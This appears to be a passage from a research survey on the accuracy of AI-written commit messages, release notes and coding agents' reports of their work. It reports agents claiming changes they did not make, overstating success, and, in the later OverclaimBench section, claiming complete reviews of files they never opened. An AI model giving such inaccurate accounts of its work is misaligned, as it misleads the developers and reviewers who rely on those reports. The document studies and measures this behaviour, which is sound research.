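In one example, a commit to the database system Apache Doris removed a line of debugging code that could make a function return zero. The altered message gave the purpose as "improved monitoring," but the real purpose was to fix a bug that the line could cause. gpt-oss-20B accepted the message under every method that Zhang and colleagues tried, including worked examples, prompts to reason step by step and 20 lines of surrounding code. Its stated reason was that removing the line made the reported number more accurate, which would help monitoring. This reasoning is sensible, and nothing in the diff contradicts it.

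Five of the six models caught fewer false purposes when given the 20 extra lines of code. Step-by-step reasoning raised the share Kimi-K2 caught to 82.2%, but the model also wrongly flagged 22.4% of correct messages, up from 17.3%.

The reason for a change often isn't in the code. Li, Petrov and colleagues (2025), in *Consider What Humans Consider*, examined what human authors use instead. They selected 262 commits whose human messages had scored well on four measures of quality, and compared each message with one that OMG, a GPT-4 system, wrote for the same commit. OMG had more than the diff, including issue reports, pull-request titles and summaries of the changed code. Even so, 177 of its 262 messages missed something the human author had considered. Many missed several things, so the shares in the table add up to more than 100%.

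| What the human author used | Share of the 177 messages that missed it | Did Li and colleagues build a tool to fetch it? |
|---|---|---|
| A goal that no linked issue states, such as adapting to an updated library | 55.9% | No |
| What a function called in the diff does | 24.9% | Yes |
| Unstated project requirements and practices | 24.3% | No |
| The type of a variable defined elsewhere | 15.3% | Yes |
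| Earlier changes in the project | 9.6% | No |
| The whole block of code around the change | 7.3% | Yes |
| Errors seen when compiling or running the program | 5.1% | No |

One commit made a test skip a computer named "master." OMG's message described this change correctly, but explained it as ensuring that the test checked only each computer's display name. The human author had written that the function getComputer cannot reach "master," which a person or a tool can find out by reading that function.

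Li and colleagues built tools for three kinds of knowledge, all of which are in the code. The other kinds were much harder to get. Automatic methods for matching commits to unlinked issues were too inaccurate to rely on. Running the program before and after each change might have revealed which errors a commit fixed, but only 33% of the versions they tried would compile and run. Some reasons were known only to the programmer, such as noticing their own copying mistake.

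Li and colleagues therefore recommend having a model improve what the programmer wrote, however rough. If the programmer gave a reason for the change, the model doesn't have to infer one.

These results apply to models that receive a finished change and explain it. An agent that made the change itself is in a better position to explain it because it has seen the request and its own test results, but it may not report them accurately.

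### Recorded and inferred reasons

The reasons given in a commit message can be recorded or inferred. A recorded reason is one that somebody stated when asking for the change, discussing it or making it, so a reader can go back to the original statement. An inferred reason is a model's best explanation of the diff. It may well be true, but it adds no evidence, since anyone with the same diff could make the same guess. A reader usually can't tell from the commit message which kind of reason it gives.

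Sun, Saha and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Fine-Grained Code Change Rationale from Multiple Software Artifacts*, looked for recorded reasons in the commit messages, issues, pull requests and reviews connected with 63 commits in five Java projects. Commit messages mostly gave the goal of a change, while the need behind it and the alternatives considered were more often in issues and pull requests. In OkHttp, a library for sending web requests, one commit message states only that the project is dropping support for ALPN, a feature for negotiating connections. Two issues explain that ALPN could crash programs on Android 4.4, and one also records workarounds the developers discussed.

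Sun and colleagues then built Argus, which uses a language model to find the sentences that state a goal, a need or an alternative, and summarizes them. On 50 commits set aside for testing, it found 93.2% of the relevant sentences, but only 51.4% of the sentences it picked were relevant. Evaluators nevertheless rated its summaries accurate, and 12 Java programmers found them useful for understanding unfamiliar changes.

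This method's main advantage for accountability is that a summary can come with the sentences it was drawn from. A reader can see who gave the reason and when, and can discard a sentence that doesn't belong. The people in the discussion may still have been mistaken, or the developers may have changed their plan afterwards, but a reader can investigate both possibilities. When a model has inferred the reason, the reader has no comparable source to investigate.

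Ren and colleagues tested whether giving a model the issue text improves its commit messages. They calculated BLEU scores on 1,061 commits and used the same 50 commits as before for the human ratings. The table shows averages across their four model settings.

| What the model received | BLEU | Completeness, 1–5 | Correctness, 1–5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diff | 14.5 | 3.50 | 4.60 |
| Diff and issue | 17.9 | 3.66 | 4.63 |
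| Diff and structured summary of the issue | 16.2 | 3.70 | 4.61 |
| Diff, issue and a similar past commit | 23.2 | 3.23 | 4.41 |
| (Human message) | – | 3.18 | 4.01 |

Adding the issue text made messages somewhat more complete and left correctness about the same. This is a good result because a message that gives a reason contains more claims, and each extra claim could be wrong. Here the extra claims came from the issue text, and the raters could check them against it.

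Adding a similar past commit, together with its message and issue, produced by far the highest BLEU scores but lowered correctness and completeness in all four settings. A team that chose its system by BLEU alone would therefore have picked the least correct version. Ren and colleagues suggest that the models either picked up unrelated details from the old commit or overlooked parts of the new one.

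Issue text can't help when a commit doesn't refer to an issue. Ren and colleagues started with 249,830 commits from well-organized Apache projects and dropped 142,339 of them (57%) because they contained no recognizable issue reference. Even a correct link can mislead, because a commit may fix only part of the problem the issue describes. A model given the whole issue might then generate a message that describes the whole problem as solved.

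Some systems infer the reason for a change when they don't have one. *Beyond Similarity-Based Generation* (2026) describes a system called TraceMsg that writes separate "What" and "Why" parts for each message. The paper acknowledges that the diff usually can't fully reveal the intent, so TraceMsg gives the most plausible explanation and then uses the message to search for the issue behind the commit. This is a reasonable way to find lost links, but if the inferred reason is wrong, the search may favor an issue that happens to match it, and the match could make the guess look confirmed to a later reader.

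A made-up issue number would be worse, because it presents an inferred reason as a recorded one. *CommitLLM* (2026), which describes another message generator, lists filtering out fake issue numbers as future work. Unlike a false purpose, a fake number is easy to catch, because a program can look up whether the issue exists. Checking that the issue is about the change takes more work.

A simple remedy would be to label each reason with its source, such as "from issue 123," "from the request" or "inferred from the diff." Readers would then know which reasons to verify before relying on them. Better checking can't replace these labels, because a checker that sees only the diff will tend to find the writer's guess plausible too.

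### The agent-skill audit

One recent figure seems to show that commit messages are far less reliable than any of these results suggest. Wu, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study of Downstream Adaptation for Agent Skills*, report that 59.8% of the kinds of change that commit messages asserted had no match in the actual changes. (This is a different team from the Wu and colleagues who tested six models on commit messages.)

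A skill is a package of instructions, sometimes with scripts, that an agent loads for a particular sort of task. Wu, Gong and colleagues studied how people adapt published skills in their own copies of six popular collections. They sorted the adaptations into 46 patterns, such as adding a step to a procedure or translating the text. For 277 copies, they compared the labels a Claude model assigned from the changes themselves with those it assigned from the commit messages alone. Two of the authors reviewed both sets of labels.

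Wu, Gong and colleagues attribute the adaptations to "developers" and do not separate messages that people wrote from those that models wrote. They also deleted automatically generated lines at the end of messages, where coding agents often identify themselves. People who customize skills for coding agents probably use those agents to make commits too, so many of the messages may be machine-written, but the study can't show how many. Its figure is therefore not evidence about whether models or people write better messages.

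The share of assertions without a match also can't be read as a rate of false messages, because a true message can fall into a different category from the change it describes. If someone adds a rule that an agent must ask before deleting files, a labeller who sees only the message might file it under "hard constraint," while one who sees the change might choose "consent gate." The message would then count as an assertion without a match, although it is accurate. Each comparison also covers a whole branch, which may contain many commits. If one commit added a step and a later one removed it, the first message would be true of its own diff but would match nothing in the final result.

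The audit also found that the messages identified at least one of the patterns in the change in 84.5% of cases, but covered only 63.4% of the patterns on average. These omissions matter because a skill's instructions control what an agent does, and 18.6% of all the adaptations in the wider study added text matching a list of security-sensitive patterns, such as access to files containing passwords.

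The messages also explained reasons poorly, although only 9.0% of the 277 sets gave none. The most common kind of reason, found in 76.2% of the sets, was an objective, such as adding a feature or supporting another platform. Wu, Gong and colleagues point out that these objectives describe what the change does, not why anyone needed it. Sun and colleagues found the same pattern in commits to Java projects from 2021 or earlier, before coding agents were in use. People were therefore already leaving out the need behind a change, and models that learn from their messages can be expected to do the same.

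## Tests of generated release notes and changelogs

Changelogs are usually written from commit messages rather than from the code, and most of their readers never look at the diff. A program that generates changelogs can repeat errors from the commit messages, and it can also omit changes. The most serious omission is a breaking change, one that stops other people's code from working, such as a removed function or a renamed setting.

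### How a generator builds a changelog

*LLM-Augmented Release Intelligence* (Bhati, 2026) describes a generator that summarizes changes for a software platform's own engineers each time code moves a stage closer to release. It must collect the commits that differ between the two stages before the code moves, because afterwards the two copies are identical and Git has no difference to list. The model then receives at most 50 of these commits, and any others are left out of its input.

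The generator also sorts commits by type. In projects that follow Conventional Commits, each message starts with a label, such as "feat" for a new feature, "refactor" for reorganised code or "chore" for routine upkeep. In other projects, a program has to work out the label. In *Conventional Commit Classification using Large Language Models and Prompt Engineering*, Al Hasan, Quadir and Tawhid (2026) gave three open models the diffs of 3,200 commits from one database project. The models chose the correct label from six options for between 32% and 62% of the commits. Even the top score is doubtful, because the figures published with it almost exactly match what a model would get by giving every commit the same label.

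The labels matter because the generator uses them to drop minor commits. Bhati's filter removes commits whose first line starts with "chore," "refactor" or one of four similar labels, and those containing words such as "bump" or "revert." This typically cuts the list by 40% to 60%, but it can easily remove a breaking change. *Towards Better Comprehension of Breaking Changes in the NPM Ecosystem* (Kong, Liu and colleagues, 2024) gives an example of a commit with the label "refactor" on its first line and a warning below it that the "compiler" setting is now called "runtimeCompiler." Bhati's filter would drop this commit. Dropping reverts can also create false entries. If developers add a feature and revert it before the release, the filter keeps only the first commit, and the changelog lists a feature that isn't in the release.

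This kind of filter suits agents' work even less than people's. In *Safer Builders, Risky Maintainers*, Ferdous, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) searched 7,191 Python pull requests by agents and 1,402 by people for potential breaking changes, such as removed functions. Agents made fewer overall, but theirs were concentrated in the types of pull request that filters drop. The table gives the share of changed files that contained a potential breaking change.

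| Type of change | Agents | People |
|---|---|---|
| New feature | 2.89% | 7.74% |
| Bug fix | 2.69% | 5.32% |
| Refactoring | 6.72% | 4.36% |
| Chore | 9.35% | 4.95% |

Some of these changes would affect only functions that nobody outside the project uses. But descriptions of agents' refactoring work may not reveal the serious ones. *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (2026) found that when such descriptions didn't match the code, the most common fault was understating the scope of the change.

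If release notes omit a breaking change, users can't rely on the version number to warn them. Under a common convention, a project raises the first number whenever it makes a breaking change, but the literature review *Breaking Changes in Software Ecosystems* (2026) found that projects routinely make such changes without raising it.

After filtering, some generators merge related commits. *SmartNote* (Daneshyan, He and colleagues, 2025) combines all the commits from one pull request into one entry, then has a model merge entries on the same subject. In one release of the program Sniffnet, 22 commits that mentioned translation became 10 entries. If one of the merged commits also made an incompatible change, the combined entry can easily omit it.

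Finally, a model rewrites the entries for their readers. It might turn the renamed "compiler" setting into "simplified configuration," which is true but doesn't help someone whose program has stopped working. Bhati also warns that the same commits can produce different reports, with borderline changes appearing in one run but not the next. The prompt therefore tells the model to include every feature and fix. Bhati did not measure the reports' accuracy and leaves checking them against the commit list to future work.

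### Commit messages, commit trees and raw diffs

*ReleaseEval* (Meng, Ren and Visser, 2025) tested which input works best for generating release notes. Its dataset matches 94,987 release notes from 3,369 GitHub projects to the commits made since the previous version. Models had to reproduce each note from the commit messages, from the raw diffs, or from a commit tree, which lists the messages with symbols showing where branches split and joined.

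The table shows BLEU scores for four of the five models that Meng and colleagues trained on these data. The last two columns show three experts' ratings of 100 of Ministral's notes for each input, on a scale from 1 to 5.

| Input | T5 | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Ministral 8B | Completeness | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commit messages | 22.43 | 36.42 | 37.79 | 37.42 | 3.83 | 3.59 |
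| Commit tree | 27.61 | 41.19 | 42.64 | 42.77 | 4.02 | 3.68 |
| Raw diffs | 18.20 | 19.00 | 33.91 | 32.79 | 3.65 | 2.79 |

All the models did best with the commit tree and worst with the diffs. This is probably partly because many small projects seem to reuse their commit messages word for word in their release notes, as Meng and colleagues found, so a model that copies its input will score well. No model reached a BLEU score of 8 without training on the benchmark, and the largest, Qwen2.5 72B, scored about 3.4 with each input.

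The experts also found the notes written from diffs repetitive and less clear. The average diff was nearly 100 times as long as the average commit message. Newer models can process much more text at once and may handle diffs better.

A generator that receives only messages can't detect errors in them, so the input that gives the best scores also passes on every error. BLEU scores don't reveal these errors or the ones that the generator adds. In the one example that Meng and colleagues print in full, the note written from the commit tree scored 66.28, far above the other two. They fairly describe it as capturing nearly all the critical changes, but it credits at least six changes to the wrong people, names the wrong person as a new contributor and gives the wrong version numbers, so it can't be relied on to show who made a change.

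As with commit messages, the human-written reference notes have gaps. The experts rated 1,000 of them on four qualities, and completeness had the lowest average, at 3.85.

AI-written messages may also leave out the broader explanation that a changelog needs most. In July 2026 the engineer Kenton Varda, whom Willison quotes, banned AI-written change descriptions from his team. He complained that they repeated details obvious from the code and left out the broader explanation of what it was doing. A generator working from such descriptions would have to guess at that explanation.

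### What SmartNote's raters judged

SmartNote gives GPT-4o both the message and the diff for each commit. It works in five stages. It first collects the commits and pull requests, then chooses settings such as the writing style, labels each commit and scores its importance, summarises the changes, and finally merges, trims and reorders the entries.

The importance score comes from a separate program that Daneshyan and colleagues trained on 21,882 past releases. In training, a commit counted as important if the maintainers had linked to it in their release notes, which they did for about a fifth of commits. SmartNote will therefore tend to leave out whatever maintainers usually leave out. Users can change the minimum score, but Daneshyan and colleagues contradict themselves about the effect. They write that SmartNote removes entries below the minimum, but they advise raising the minimum to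 include more changes.

SmartNote's choice of writing style carries a different risk. For some projects it would normally quote the commit messages, but if it rates them as too poor, it switches to a style that also explains the reasons for changes and their effects. Because the commit messages in those projects record less, more of the reasons it gives will be inferred.

On 23 projects, Daneshyan and colleagues compared SmartNote with the maintainers' own notes and two other generators. One was DeepRelease, an older neural system that summarises pull requests, and the other was Conventional Changelog, a popular program that arranges commits by their labels. Seventeen people, mostly open-source developers and researchers, rated the notes from 1 to 5 without knowing which generator had produced them.

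| | SmartNote | DeepRelease | Maintainers | Conventional Changelog |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.00 | 3.39 | 3.71 | 2.74 |
| Clarity | 4.06 | 2.97 | 3.81 | 2.71 |
| Conciseness | 3.35 | 3.03 | 3.68 | 2.52 |
| Organisation | 4.10 | 3.42 | 3.52 | 2.61 |
| Share of commits mentioned | 81% | 41% | 31% | 13% |

SmartNote did better than the maintainers on everything except conciseness. GPT-4o mentioned only 30% of commits when it received the changes without SmartNote's extra stages, so those stages clearly helped. One of the notes GPT-4o wrote this way summarized part of a release as "various code quality improvements and refactoring," which could conceal renamed settings. SmartNote can also leave out too much. For the project Jan, it produced two entries, while Conventional Changelog produced 16.

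Raters did not score factual accuracy separately. It was part of the clarity rating, which covered whether a note reflected the changes "accurately and understandably," so a well-written false entry could still score highly. The raters chose projects they knew and looked at the release pages, but the procedure did not require them to compare entries with diffs. The automatic measures did not test accuracy either. They counted a commit as mentioned whether the entry about it was true or false, and they measured clarity with readability formulas and a count of technical terms.

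### Counts of missing and false entries

Modrzejewski, Rokita and Neumann (2026), in *How Python Audio Libraries Change Across Releases*, measured omissions by checking release notes against the code. They looked for modules (files of code that other programs can import) that were present in one release and gone in the next. In 195 releases, 1,211 modules or groups of modules disappeared, and the release notes contained the names of only 8.9% of them. Many of those matches were accidental, since a module may have a common name like "data." After checking a sample by hand, they estimated the true figure at 4.3%.

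The notes may have announced some removals in other words. Three language models classified 30.1% of the removals as announced, though nobody checked these classifications against human judgements. Even by that count, about 70% of the removals went unannounced. One release of the speech program Coqui TTS moved several modules, which would break any program that imported them from the old location, but none of the eight entries in its notes mentioned the move. The study doesn't separate AI-written notes from others, so its figures show the standard that generators have to beat and the kind of notes that one of them, SmartNote, learns from.

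Developers often do record breaking changes somewhere. Kong and colleagues sampled commits from popular JavaScript projects and ran each project's existing tests before and after each commit. They found 173 commits that broke the tests, and developers had documented 165 of them in a commit message, changelog, issue or pull request. The two studies cover different languages and count different things, but it seems likely that many breaking changes are lost between the commit and the release note, which is the step that a generator takes over.

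Modrzejewski and colleagues suggest that generators add a list of removed modules and functions, which a program can compute from the code without a language model. Such a list would have included the Coqui TTS change. But it would miss most of the breaking changes that Kong and colleagues studied, because 68.1% of them changed how something behaved without changing its name. Rerunning the old tests on the new code detected 81% of the documented breaking changes, so projects would benefit from using both methods.

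False entries are harder to count. The closest figures for recent agents come from user documentation. *DoGBench* (Liu, Silva and colleagues, 2026) had seven agents update documentation after code changes or reports of gaps. Of 1,267 updates, 36.6% contained technical inaccuracies, 45.5% left out something the reader needed to complete a task, and 6.1% contained made-up content. These rates probably overstate the problem for changelogs, whose entries are much shorter and leave less room for error.

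The agents also had to decide whether a change needed documenting, which is like deciding what belongs in a changelog. GPT-5.5 made 79 of the 82 necessary updates but also updated the documentation in 25 of 35 cases where no update was needed. Claude Opus 4.8 made only five unnecessary updates but missed 17 necessary ones. For a record of breaking changes, GPT-5.5's fault is less serious because readers can skip unnecessary entries.

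### A release of 40 commits

A simple calculation shows how errors in commit messages add up in a changelog. It makes these assumptions:

- The release has 40 commits, and the changelog has one line for each of 32 of them, which is close to SmartNote's 81%.
- Either 2% or 20% of the commit messages are wrong, the same two rates as in the earlier estimate of false alarms.
- The generator repeats every error in the messages it uses and adds none of its own. Errors are independent of each other and no likelier in the commits it drops.
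- The automatic check compares each line with its diff. It catches 63.8% of wrong lines and flags 14.05% of sound ones, the corrected averages from the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues. Someone then corrects every wrong line that it flags.

| Expected result per release | 2% wrong | 20% wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong lines without a check | 0.64 | 6.4 |
| Wrong lines after the check | 0.23 | 2.3 |
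| Sound lines flagged by mistake | 4.4 | 3.6 |
| Chance of at least one wrong line without a check | 48% | Over 99% |
| Chance of at least one wrong line after the check | 21% | 91% |

Even at the 2% rate, about half of all unchecked releases would contain a false line. The check cuts this to about a fifth, but someone has to review about five flagged lines per release. That is much less work than reading 32 diffs, so a check that would be a nuisance on every commit may be worth running once per release.

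None of these checks would find a breaking change among the eight commits the changelog omits. About 1% of the commits that Kong and colleagues sampled broke the project's tests. At that rate, a generator that dropped eight commits at random would omit a breaking change in about one release in 12. If it dropped 40% to 60% of commits, as Bhati's filter does, it would omit one in about one release in every four to six. A generator that ranks commits well by importance should omit fewer breaking changes, and one that drops agents' chores and refactoring might omit more.

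To find these omissions, a reviewer has to start from the 40 diffs and look for each important change in the changelog. Language models may be poor at this kind of check. *LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (2026) reports that models checking medical notes could confirm what was there but tended not to notice what was missing.

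## Agents' accounts of their work compared with their logs

An agent has seen the request and its own test results, so its account of its work should be more reliable than a message a model wrote from a diff alone. Researchers can test this by comparing the account with the log, but logs of real work are hard to obtain. The largest study of agents' descriptions compared them only with the code.

### Pull-request descriptions that don't fit the change

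In *Analyzing Message-Code Inconsistency in AI Coding Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, Gong, Pinna and colleagues examined 23,247 pull requests that five coding agents opened on GitHub. They drew on AIDev, a public collection of agents' pull requests, and used only projects that at least 100 users had marked with a star. There were too many descriptions to read, so they gave each one a score from 0 to 1:

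$$s = 0.3\,s_s + 0.4\,s_f + 0.3\,s_t$$

The first term, scope, measures whether the length of the description suits the size of the change. The second, files, measures whether the agent changed the kinds of file the description mentions, such as tests. The third, task, measures whether the wording suits the type of work. The second term has the most weight because files are the easiest to verify. The 406 descriptions (1.7%) that scored below 0.61 were counted as badly mismatched.

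The real share of badly mismatched descriptions is probably higher. Two of the paper's authors read 600 of the pull requests to test the score and found that it had a precision of 0.742 and a recall of 0.548. Those figures are consistent with 42 badly mismatched descriptions in the sample, of which the score flagged 23 and missed 19. If bad mismatches were as common among all the unflagged pull requests as among those in the sample, about 4.6% of the whole collection would be badly mismatched. This estimate may be too high, because low scores were about three times as common in the sample as in the whole collection.

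Even 4.6% would not be the rate of false claims, because Gong and colleagues counted partly mismatched descriptions as sound and relied on three indirect clues. For example, if the login fix came with a new test file, the agent could claim that it had tested a slow-starting login service when it had run nothing, and the score would not drop.

Of 432 partly or badly mismatched pull request descriptions sorted by hand, 45.4% claimed changes that the agent had not made, which was the most common fault. Another 22.0% understated the scope of the change, and 18.8% contained only placeholder or boilerplate text.

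Many descriptions of missing changes may have been plans rather than false reports of finished work. GitHub Copilot wrote 234 of the 406 badly mismatched descriptions, and 74% of its classified faults were claims of changes it had not made. Gong and colleagues advise reviewers to check that the diff isn't empty and to look for phrases such as "I'm starting to work on it," which suggests that agents often described work they planned but never did. Reviewers merged only eight of Copilot's 234, so few of these descriptions entered a project's permanent history.

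The study has no human pull requests for comparison. Pham and Ghaleb (2026), in *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment*, compared samples of agents' and people's pull requests, but they measured how similar texts were in meaning, not whether they were true. They had an older model write a commit message from each diff and measured how closely the real message resembled it. Agents scored 0.72 and people 0.68. For pull-request descriptions, the researchers measured similarity to the commit messages, and people scored slightly higher, at 0.88 against 0.86 for agents.

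Neither result shows who was more accurate. A pull-request description and the commit messages under it usually have the same author, so they can agree and both be wrong. If an agent mistakenly concludes that its tests passed, it will probably report that in both places.

### Whether reviewers notice

In the study by Gong and colleagues, reviewers accepted 28.3% of the badly mismatched pull requests and 80.0% of the rest. Copilot accounts for much of this gap, so it is limited evidence that reviewers catch bad descriptions. Many of Copilot's mismatched pull requests may have contained no finished work to accept, and reviewers accepted only 3.4% of them. Without Copilot, the acceptance rates are about 62% and 82%. Of the other four agents, only OpenAI's Codex had a difference too large to put down to chance.

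Gong and colleagues also controlled for the agent, the type of task and the size of the change in a statistical model, and mismatches were still associated with lower acceptance. That makes a real link likely, but it may not be because reviewers spotted the mismatch, since an agent that abandons a task halfway will leave both a poor description and poor code. They also report that changes with mismatches took longer to merge, at 55.8 hours against 16.0, although the figures calculated from their breakdown by agent are about 34 and 13.

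Two other studies found little connection between acceptance and the quality of commit messages. *A Task-Level Evaluation of AI Agents in Open-Source Projects* (Rahman, Rabbi and Zibran, 2026) used a trained classifier that labels a message good if it states what changed and why. The table gives each agent's averages across types of task.

| Agent | Pull requests accepted | Good commit messages |
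|---|---|---|
| Codex | 83% | 32% |
| Cursor | 67% | 63% |
| Claude Code | 66% | 68% |
| Devin | 55% | 57% |
| Copilot | 45% | 41% |

Rahman and colleagues conclude that message quality and acceptance don't align, because Codex had the highest acceptance and the worst messages. But the other four agents rank in nearly the same order on both measures. Codex is also unusual because 98.2% of its pull requests received no review comments, so many of the people who merged its work may never have read the messages. A comparison of five agents can't settle whether message quality and acceptance are related, since people use different agents on different projects.

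*Insights into Security-Related AI-Generated Pull Requests* (Rabbi, Turzo and colleagues, 2026) applied the same classifier to 2,823 commit messages in 675 pull requests about security. Of the messages rated good, 45.6% belonged to accepted pull requests, compared with 58.0% of those rated poor. Reviewers are unlikely to have preferred poor messages, and the pattern is not consistent across agents. Good messages were associated with higher acceptance for Codex (95.8% against 88.5%) and lower acceptance for Devin (36.9% against 54.0%), while the difference for each of the other three agents was less than four percentage points. The study also counts messages rather than pull requests, so a pull request with 20 commits has 20 times the weight of a pull request with one.

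These two studies share two authors, a classifier and a source of data, so they are closer to one piece of evidence than two. They also don't really contradict Gong and colleagues, who looked at pull-request descriptions with gross mismatches. The classifier checks whether a commit message gives a reason, but not whether the reason is true, so it would rate a false message with a confident explanation as good and an accurate message that only describes the change as poor.

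Reviewers seem to reject pull requests with plainly wrong or empty descriptions at least sometimes, and to care little about how well an agent explains its commits. It is still unclear whether they notice a plausible false claim, because none of these studies showed reviewers the same change with a true and a false description.

### What agents reported and what their logs show

*Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (Yang, He and colleagues, 2026) uses *SWE-chat* (2026), a dataset of logged real sessions between developers and coding agents in public projects. The dataset includes the whole conversation, the agent's commands and edits, and a record of whether the person or the agent wrote each line of code.

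The researchers picked 500 sessions at random, took one report from each where they could, and discarded those that weren't about the agent's work, which left 435. One author checked each report against the conversation and log that preceded it, and another verified the result. They counted a claim as unfaithful if the log contradicted it or if the agent had claimed more than the log established, but not merely because it lacked a test. Of the 435 reports, 162 (37.24%) contained at least one unfaithful claim.

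Most reports contained no unfaithful claims. Of the 162 that contained any, 62 had one, 43 had two and 57 had three or more. The scores that Yang and colleagues give for their detector, described below, imply that 484 of the 2,356 claims they could settle, about one in five, were unfaithful. At least 336 of those must come from the 57 worst reports, which make up 13% of the sample.

With 435 reports, chance alone could shift the 37.24% by four or five points either way. The choice of sessions could shift it further. Developers had to opt in to logging, which favours early adopters, and sessions that ended in abandoned work may have left no public log. Yang and colleagues present the figure as a description of their sample, not as an estimate for all of SWE-chat or for company projects.

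#### The kinds of unfaithful claim

A separate analysis covers 339 claims that users challenged and agents then admitted were faulty. It sorts these claims into four categories and eleven subtypes.

| Category | Subtype | Claims | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misreported observations (45) | Quantities | 11 | Reporting 14 pending tasks when there were ten |
| | Actions taken | 13 | Counting a button among seven places that got a help text, when it had none |
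| | Results of checks | 21 | Calling code clean after filtering the checker's output down to one line |
| Misattributed evidence (28) | Source | 3 | Tracing a piece of a web page to the wrong component |
| | Object | 13 | Crediting an edit of one screen to another |
| | Version | 12 | Placing a fix in a pull request that had merged before the fix existed |
| Overstated success (235) | Completeness | 110 | Reporting a task as done when the change had gone to the wrong place |
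| | Conditions | 71 | Promising up to 20,000 results when the search page still asked for 100 |
| | Proof that it works | 56 | Promising a normal start after a test with a stand-in for the real program |
| Faulty explanations (42) | Causes | 25 | Blaming one audio component for silence without isolating it |
| | Technical rules | 17 | Stating that a tool prints no closing message in trial runs, when it does |

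Some claims belong to more than one row, so the numbers add up to more than 339. Overstated success makes up 69.3% of the claims, but the table counts only faults that users noticed. A developer will soon notice that a feature doesn't work but may never learn that the agent gave the wrong cause for a bug. Faulty explanations are therefore probably more common than the table shows, and they do more lasting harm to a project's memory because nothing later forces anyone to correct them.

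In one case, an agent reported that a task was complete when it wasn't. A user had asked it to update a pull request that had conflicts with the rest of the project. The agent merged the changes, ran 225 tests successfully, uploaded the result and reported "Done." But the pull request came from a contributor's own copy of the project, and the agent had uploaded its work to the main copy. When the user objected that the conflicts were still there, the agent tried uploading to a different branch name, which changed nothing, before it found the contributor's copy and uploaded the work there. The agent had taken every action it reported, so anyone who checked only that the tests had passed would have accepted the report.

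The miscounted tasks in the table show how an error can get into a lasting record. An agent created four files, each describing a task for later, and reported that the number of pending tasks had gone from 6 to 14. When the user questioned the count, the agent listed the folder, found 10 files, and corrected the number both in its account and in a status file called STATE.md. The correction then went into a pull request. If the user had not checked the arithmetic, the wrong count would have stayed in STATE.md, which later sessions might consult.

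#### The cost of putting it right

Yang and colleagues followed 286 of the challenged cases to the end. Users wrote an average of 4.3 further messages (median 3), and the agent spent an average of 12.7 minutes (median 5.6) responding and running commands. A few long cases raise the average time. These times exclude the user's reading and thinking, and they include repairs to unfinished work that would have been needed even if the agent had reported honestly.

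Users expressed dissatisfaction in 40.3% of their messages in sessions where the agent misreported its work, compared with 17.9% in other sessions. Broken software annoys people even when the agent reports it accurately, so the false reports can't explain the whole difference. False claims that nobody challenges probably do more harm, but the study could not measure it.

#### Automatic checking against the log

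FaithDetector, the checker that Yang and colleagues built, runs on OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. It receives a report and the log up to that point, lists the claims it can check, and gives a verdict on each one with the evidence. Its instructions draw on the categories in the table. The baseline was the same model, given the same material but only a short request to find unfaithful claims. The counts below were calculated from the percentages in the paper.

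| | FaithDetector | Baseline |
|---|---|---|
| Unfaithful claims caught | 421 of 484 | 289 of 484 |
| Sound claims flagged by mistake | 42 of 1,872 | 78 of 1,872 |
| Macro-F1 | 93.06% | 80.42% |

Macro-F1 averages the results for the two kinds of claim, so a detector can't score well just by passing everything. One agent reported a list with "infinite scroll," but the code loaded more items only when the user pressed a button. FaithDetector flagged this mismatch, which the baseline missed. Some of FaithDetector's false alarms came from being too strict. For example, it flagged a claim that an installation command had created a file, because the agent had not looked at the file afterwards, even though that command normally creates it.

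GPT-6 Astra caught 87% of wrong accounts and flagged 2.2% of sound ones when it checked them against the logs. The earlier models in the benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, which checked commit messages against diffs, caught 63.8% of wrong messages and flagged 14% of sound ones. The log probably helps, but GPT-6 Astra is also a far stronger model, so we can't tell from this comparison how much the log contributed.

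The 87% may overstate FaithDetector's performance. Yang and colleagues acknowledge that the human annotations may share its errors, and they leave searching the reports for claims beyond those extracted for the study to future work. The comparison is also between two whole procedures, and the baseline might have closed part of the gap if it had gone through the report claim by claim, even without the categories.

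False alarms would become a problem again if agents made fewer unfaithful claims. At the present rate of about one unfaithful claim in five, only 9% of FaithDetector's alarms were false. If just 2% of claims were unfaithful and the detector's accuracy stayed the same, 56% of its alarms would be false.

#### Why 1.7% and 37.24% can both be right

The two rates measure different things. Gong and colleagues counted pull requests whose description, taken as a whole, matched the change poorly. Yang and colleagues counted any report with at least one overstated claim, so longer reports had more chances to be counted. With about six claims per report, an agent could get five right and its report could still count toward the 37.24%.

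The two figures also rest on different evidence. The misdirected pull request above involved a real merge and 225 passing tests, so a description of it would probably have matched the diff. Only the log and the state of the contributor's copy showed that the agent had not delivered the work. The higher figure is the better measure of how often an agent's account misleads in some respect, while the lower one is closer to how often a description is useless as a guide to the change.

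### Reviews of files that agents never opened

Sessions from real projects differ in too many ways to show what makes an agent misreport its work. In a controlled test, researchers can give every agent the same task and record exactly what it did. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026) does this with OverclaimBench, a set of five tasks in which an agent must review a large collection of files and write a one-page brief.

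Three of the tasks involve code, such as a security audit of a billing service. Of the other two, one involves mathematical proofs and the other a software team's list of planned work. The collections range from 100 files to more than 500, and all fit within the models' context windows. The researchers planted one to four serious defects in each, such as a backup job that reports success while failing. They instructed agents to state how they had scoped their review, but did not pressure them to claim success.

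Each of the twelve models did every task 20 times, except Gemini 3.1 Pro, which refused the three code tasks. This left 1,140 runs. The researchers counted a file as opened if a command returned to the agent at least one line found only in that file. Claude Opus 4.8 then compared each agent's reply and brief with the list of unopened files and sorted the runs.

| What the agent did | Share of runs | Planted defects missed |
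|---|---|---|
| Opened every file | 32.1% | 32.4% |
| Left files unopened and disclosed it | 13.3% | 76.8% |
| Left files unopened and didn't mention it | 18.7% | 42.0% |
| Left files unopened and claimed a complete review | 35.9% | 58.2% |

Agents left files unopened in 67.9% of runs, and in 80.4% of those runs they misled the user, either by not mentioning it or by making a false claim. This second rate ranged by model from 59.0% for Claude Opus 5 to 96.2% for GPT-5.6-luna.

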